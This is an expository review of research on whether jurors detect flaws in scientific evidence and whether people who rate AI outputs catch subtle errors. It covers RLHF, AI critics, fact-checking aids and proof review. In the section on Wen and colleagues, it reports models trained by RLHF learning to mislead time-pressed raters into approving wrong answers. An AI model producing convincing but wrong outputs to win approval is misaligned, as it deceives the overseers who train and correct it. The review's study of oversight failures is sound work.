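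Courts would have to make sure such a lesson was fair to both sides. The Federal Judicial Center made a 17-minute video to explain patents to jurors, and some patent lawyers objected to its pictures. Shots of conscientious patent examiners seemed to favour patent holders, and shots of piles of applications the other side. A lesson on research design could seem just as partisan if its examples resembled one expert's study. Jonathan Koehler has proposed going further by giving jurors comprehensive training and excluding those who fail a test. Hans and Saks object that this could make juries less representative of the community.

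Jurors can instead be given a tutorial on the science in a case. In an Australian experiment, an expert spent 12 minutes explaining DNA profiling and five explaining random match probabilities, the chance that a randomly chosen person would match a sample. Mock jurors who heard the tutorial understood DNA identification better than those who heard no expert evidence. But such a tutorial, like the lawyers' courses on DNA, would probably not help anyone evaluate a psychologist's experiment.

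### Whether a jury knows more than its members

Even without training, jurors who understand a flaw may be able to explain it to the others. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, cites survey data in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group. Probably fewer people can recognise a confound. If only one in ten could do so unaided, a jury of twelve would include at least one of them about 72% of the time, and a jury of six about 47%.

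Deliberation seems to help jurors understand scientific facts. In *Science in the Jury Box*, Valerie Hans and colleagues showed 480 people from a jury pool a mock trial with evidence from mitochondrial DNA, which can link a hair to a suspect. Jurors understood the evidence better after deliberating. Hans and Saks report that in an experiment on this kind of evidence, jurors who had understood least gained the most. Some of that gain may be a statistical effect, since people who score unusually low on one test tend to score closer to average on the next. The jurors were also learning facts about DNA, and it is easier to check whether they learned those facts than whether they could tell good research from bad.

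### Two experts and 32 juries

*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) tested jurors' ability to detect methodological flaws. The researchers had measured students' need for cognition some weeks earlier, and recruited 192 who scored in the top or bottom third. Each six-person jury had three members from each third.

The students listened to a trial in which a man blamed his colon cancer on PCBs at work. One expert had found a link between PCBs and cancer in rats, and the other had not. One study had a control group, exposed the rats to PCBs in a realistic way, and had been peer reviewed and published. The other had none of these strengths. The researchers varied which side had the stronger study, so jurors could not do well just by favouring plaintiffs or companies.

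Lawyers questioned both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. Half the juries also heard the weaker expert questioned about the flaws in his study. Each student gave a verdict, stated how confident they were in it and rated both experts. Each jury then had half an hour to reach a unanimous verdict, after which the students answered again individually. The researchers called a verdict "scientifically accurate" if it agreed with the stronger expert.

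The table shows how credible the students found each expert, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Questions to the weaker expert | Stronger expert, before deliberation | Stronger expert, after | Weaker expert, before deliberation | Weaker expert, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials, fees and flaws in the study | 4.52 | 5.07 | 4.45 | 3.52 |
| Credentials and fees only | 4.64 | 4.76 | 4.88 | 4.36 |

Among students who heard questions about the flaws, the gap between the experts grew from 0.07 points before deliberation to 1.55 afterwards, as they came to trust the stronger expert more and the weaker one less. Students who did not hear those questions favoured the weaker expert by 0.24 points before deliberation and the stronger one by 0.40 afterwards. The informed questions seem to have helped mainly by giving jurors something useful to discuss. But as in Salerno and McCauley's experiment, the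 lawyers questioned only the weaker expert about his methods, so the results don't show how the stronger one would have fared.

#### Whether discussion made verdicts more accurate

Salerno and colleagues report that deliberation made individual verdicts more accurate after the informed questions, regardless of students' need for cognition. When the questions covered only credentials and fees, students low in need for cognition became less accurate during deliberation, though the decline just missed statistical significance. Those high in need for cognition did not change significantly. On this account, deliberation can make jurors rely more on surface cues if the lawyers have given them little else to discuss. Salerno and colleagues also cite research by McKimmie and colleagues in which an expert's gender affected mock jurors only after they had deliberated.

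The published averages do not fit this account well. On a 22-point scale that combined verdict with confidence, accuracy rose by 1.23 points during deliberation after the informed questions and by 1.25 points after the other questions. Yet in the statistical model, low scorers lost 3.77 points after the other questions and high scorers gained 2.12. Juries contained equal numbers of each, so average accuracy should have fallen if those estimates were typical. The evidence that informed questions made deliberation more useful is therefore stronger in the ratings of the experts than in the verdicts.

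Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the scientifically accurate verdict. About a fifth did not reach a verdict in time, which leaves roughly 13 that unanimously sided with the weaker expert. The juries that reached a verdict therefore did about as well as chance. This is surprising, because students' individual accuracy after deliberation averaged about 17 out of 22. Some students may have gone along with a verdict they privately thought was wrong.

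#### Surface cues in the right hands

The researchers recorded the deliberations and classified 1,642 comments about the experts. About 80% were about the content of the testimony, such as the missing control group. Another 14% were about surface cues, mostly the experts' credentials and how often they testified for one side. The students did discuss the science, even though many of their juries reached the wrong verdict.

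Juries that devoted a larger share of these comments to surface cues were *more* likely to reach the accurate verdict. Salerno and colleagues explain that when some jurors do not follow the argument about control groups, a juror who already favours the stronger expert might persuade them by adding that the weaker expert often testifies for companies. Consistent with this, surface comments were associated with accurate jury verdicts only when they came from students who already favoured the stronger expert, and only after the informed questions. Other jurors also rated those students as more persuasive.

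The overall result is fragile. Its *p*-value was .048, but the reported 95% confidence interval included zero, and the study had only 32 juries. The researchers also did not control what jurors said, so those on the winning side may have had more time to mention more points, and the other jurors may have called them persuasive because they won. Even if the explanation is right, the same tactic could help a juror who favours the weaker expert, although this study found no sign of that.

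### Talking about the science and judging it

McCowan, Neal and colleagues studied which jurors talk about scientific evidence. They recruited 303 jury-eligible people in Phoenix, Arizona, and formed 50 juries. Participants completed an 11-item test of scientific reasoning and measures of numeracy, need for cognition and attitudes to science. They then watched a 45-minute armed robbery trial that included mitochondrial DNA evidence, and had 45 minutes to deliberate.

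The researchers measured how much each juror said about the scientific evidence, as a share of all the words the jury spoke. The average was 4%, so in a jury of six about a quarter of the discussion concerned the science. Jurors who scored higher on scientific reasoning talked about the science more. Each extra correct answer went with about 0.3 percentage points more of the jury's discussion, so a juror with five more correct answers might contribute 5.5% instead of 4%. All four measures together explained only 5.5% of the variation in how much jurors discussed the science.

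These results do not show that better reasoners were better at judging the quality of the evidence. A juror who misunderstood the DNA database could use as many words to discuss it as one who understood it, and someone who sees a flaw may need only a sentence to point it out. In an unplanned analysis, Salerno and colleagues found that juries that made more comments were less likely to reach the accurate verdict, perhaps because divided juries take longer to agree.

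To test directly whether one juror's knowledge helps the others, researchers could give Schweitzer and Saks's training to one member of each jury, show each jury either a sound study or a confounded one, and compare the untrained members' ratings before and after deliberation. If the trained juror teaches the others to see the confound, their ratings of the confounded study should fall while their ratings of the sound one stay about the same.

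## Whether people who rate AI outputs catch subtle errors

Companies that build language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, train and check them partly by asking people to judge their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters miss an error in an answer they approve, the training can reward the error too.

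The experiments on jurors did not involve AI outputs, so they are only indirect evidence about people who rate such outputs. More direct evidence comes from experiments in which people judged AI outputs that researchers already knew to be correct or wrong. Raters can err by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a correct one. Researchers need to measure both errors, because help can produce the scepticism effect, in which people reject more outputs whether or not they are correct.

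### Convincing answers and short time limits

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgments of a model's outputs before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves.

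The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each using a different reward model. The task-specific reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the general one from people's preferences between chatbots' answers.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, after | All judgments that were mistaken, before RLHF | All judgments that were mistaken, after |
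|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

RLHF barely increased the share of outputs that were correct, but it increased the share that raters approved. When RLHF used the task-specific reward model, raters misjudged outputs more than half the time.

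A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that raters became less sensitive to the difference between right and wrong outputs, rather than more lenient towards all outputs. The approval rate and the rate of mistaken judgments both include wrong outputs that raters accepted, so the difference between the two rates depends only on how raters treated correct outputs. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points and mistakes by 14.4, so raters accepted correct programs about as often as before. For questions, if half the answers were correct, acceptance of correct answers rose by about 2 points with the general reward model and fell by about 10 with the task-specific one.

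Many raters probably failed at the first of the four steps in detecting a flaw, which is to register the feature. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. Raters used the full three minutes they had, but could seldom have checked an argument against the whole passage in that time. The students wrote only a handful of tests for each program. Faulty programs written before RLHF typically failed the first test, but some written afterwards passed them all. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540), so they were not trying less hard. Jurors, by contrast, usually register the feature but may not see why it matters.

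Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what the experiment shows about RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they report that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the stories at all. A model trained this way can do little to raise its score except sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and used a newer model with the general reward model, the share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72% during training.

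The critics did not repeat the human judgments, and their criticism does not explain away the raters' mistakes. The experiment is still good evidence that people short of time accept many wrong answers from a model trained to sound right, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

### Critiques written by AI

An AI critique could help raters by pointing to a faulty line of code and explaining what is wrong with it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then had other contractors and AI critics review it. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but the AI critics caught substantially more of the bugs. The researchers attributed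 the difference mainly to the humans' shorter reviews, but also to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs.

In a further test, on code with bugs that people had already found, reviewers who started from an AI critique wrote more complete reviews than reviewers working alone. They also made more false or trivial complaints than those working alone, but fewer than the AI critic did by itself. They had therefore filtered out some of its bad comments, which suggests they could to some extent tell good comments from bad. The test does not show how a critique would affect people's ratings of code that had nothing wrong with it.

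Critiques also seem to change ratings. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received a similarly low rating.

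These percentages come from different sets of answers, because people reviewed the critiques only when the critic had found a problem. Suppose the critic had objected to a quarter of the answers, including all the bad ones. Then 6% of all the answers would be 24% of those it objected to, so the study could have produced both percentages even if no critique had changed anyone's mind. The critiques probably did help people find some errors, but the comparison does not measure how many errors they helped find or how many good answers people marked down by mistake.

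#### Whether people can tell good criticism from bad

People reject some AI criticism when they have time to check it. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers examined 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published papers on AI. They confirmed 263 and rejected 53. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two mathematically trained experts read 29 reports from an AI judge of errors in AI-written proofs, together with the proofs. They confirmed 26 and rejected three, in which the judge had flagged a missing case that the statement did not require.

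Neither study had an independent answer key for these reports, so a plausible critique that misled an expert would look like a confirmed error. Checking can also be less independent than it seems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked scientists to assess AI-written reviews of scientific papers. One thought a criticism seemed correct but had not gone through all the code. Another wrote, "I checked the validity of this item using Claude Code," which is an AI tool.

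Even accurate critics can produce general doubt if they find something to criticise in every paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on papers with no planted errors, and most of the systems made few clearly false criticisms. One system, based on GPT-5.5, raised 131 points about 15 machine-learning papers, and a panel judged only 12 of them clearly false. But the system averaged nearly nine criticisms per paper, so a reader who judged papers by the number of criticisms would think poorly of all of them. More structured instructions cut the total to 69, of which nine were clearly false. Readers would have had fewer false points to deal with, but the share of criticisms that were clearly false rose from 9% to 13%.

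Researchers would have to test critiques on both correct and faulty outputs to learn whether the critiques help raters tell the two apart or only make them more doubtful in general. A general warning that AI answers often contain mistakes would probably produce only doubt, as New Jersey's eyewitness instruction did, because it does not tell raters where to look.

### When the AI adviser is wrong

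An AI system can also help raters by proposing an answer or collecting evidence. But raters may follow the system when it is wrong, which is when their own judgment would be most useful.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested how well people judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The raters were not specialists in fact-checking. They could search the web and took a little over two minutes per sentence on average. Working alone, they were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker. But on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

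The researchers then gave raters different kinds of help from the AI. When raters saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only its search results and quotations, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and no worse on those it had misjudged, probably because they still had to reach their own conclusion. As raters gained practice, this evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

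*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem on a larger scale. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on tasks such as checking facts, detecting deception by AI models and assessing the safety of plans. One of the two kinds of help gave raters three possible answers with reasons, in random order. The other split the task into smaller questions, most of which the AI had usually answered already. The table shows how often the most common answer among three raters was right.

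| Help from AI | All items | Items the AI got wrong, without help | Items the AI got wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | – | – |
| Three possible answers | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Raters became much worse at correcting the AI's errors but did better on items the AI got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A developer who looked only at the average would miss the problem. Offering alternative answers did not solve it. When the AI's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of items about deception and 16% on a set about values.

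The shift in raters' judgments is clearer for the plans. Raters missed 10.3% of detailed unsafe plans without help, 18.8% when given the three possible answers, and 15.1% when given the smaller questions. With help, they also judged safe plans more accurately. This looks more like a general shift towards approval, the reverse of the scepticism effect, than better detection. But Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not establish that the help caused these changes.

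#### Doctors and medical advice

Experts can miss subtle errors too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

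Physicians switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and gave up their own answer 35.4% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. So they did discriminate between good and bad advice, but imperfectly. Jain and colleagues cite research in which making an initial decision reduced over-reliance on AI, so the physicians might have accepted more bad advice if they had not answered first.

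Physicians were more willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, when they thought at least one source supported its answer. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the AI, compared with 23 of 25 if they thought none did. When the AI was right, they were more likely to adopt its advice if they thought a source supported it (76.9% against 34.0%). However, Chanda and colleagues did not assign these opinions, and physicians who found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, although they had been told to judge the two separately.

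Some raters may notice that an answer cites sources without considering their content, unlike a physician who reads a source and is misled by it. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, much as a juror might rely on an expert's credentials. Explanations may have a similar effect. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which AI-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. That finding alone does not show worse judgment, because more agreement is harmful only if it extends to wrong diagnoses.

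Doctors can catch many errors when they know what the output should contain. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Jurors, however, have been best at detecting a missing control group, which is also an omission. People probably notice an omission more easily when they expect the missing item to be there.

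### Proofs that only specialists can check

Some AI outputs are so difficult that researchers can check them only by asking specialists. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a test in which mathematicians graded AI-written proofs of problems from their own research, whose solutions they had not published. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), four AI systems produced 39 proofs, and at least two specialists refereed each. The grades reflect how well the referees thought the systems did, but they cannot show how many errors the referees missed.

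The same problem affects tests of AI proof-checkers. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), a checker looked for errors in 16 of those proofs, 13 of which the referees had found flawed. It found 66% of the errors the referees had identified, and 77% of its reports matched one of those errors. The other 23% counted as false alarms, though some could have been real errors that the referees missed.

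Graders' confidence is not a reliable sign that they are correct. Wen and colleagues' raters were sometimes fully confident in wrong answers. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges marked fewer than 3% of AI-written proofs as uncertain. They also said that AI-written summaries of the proofs made them faster and better at finding errors. The researchers found no significant change in how often judges agreed with the AI model that wrote the summaries. That is some reassurance that the judges were not copying the model, but it does not show that they became more accurate.

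*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI proof-checker called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven mathematical papers released by OpenAI. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them, though the papers' main conclusions survived correction. Specialists could recognise the errors once they were pointed out, so the internal review had probably failed at the first or second step. The report does not state how much of that review was done by people, or how often OSVerify raises false alarms on sound papers.

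Careful human checking can also take a long time and cover only part of a result. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined what outside scrutiny had established about ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. By September, mathematicians had confirmed OpenAI's claim that one conjecture was false, but nobody had independently reproduced the stronger result that OpenAI had announced with it. A reader told only that experts had "confirmed" the work might think they had checked all of it.

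### Researchers judging work on their own question

People should be best at spotting errors in research on a question they have spent months studying. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own) the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model, and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if for a leading conference and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

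These reviewers completed all four steps. One noticed that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful methods and then concluded that no method of that kind could work. He recognised this as "a huge leap", marked the paper down, and rejected it. The other objected that the agent seemed to have chosen its methods after seeing the results. Their knowledge of the subject probably helped, although the flaws were not very subtle. Kirgis and colleagues describe both papers as unambiguously poor.

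Two rejections cannot show that the reviewers could tell sound papers from flawed ones, because they had no sound AI-written paper to accept. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Blind review would hide the AI authorship but might bring in less careful reviewers. When the same conference sent papers to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

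The agents had also sought AI reviews of their drafts. These included many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but listed serious ones alongside minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. One agent's own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance over many rounds. Kirgis and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper. To find out, researchers could give both the AI reviewers and the specialists a mixture of sound and flawed papers on the same question, without saying which were flawed or who had written them.
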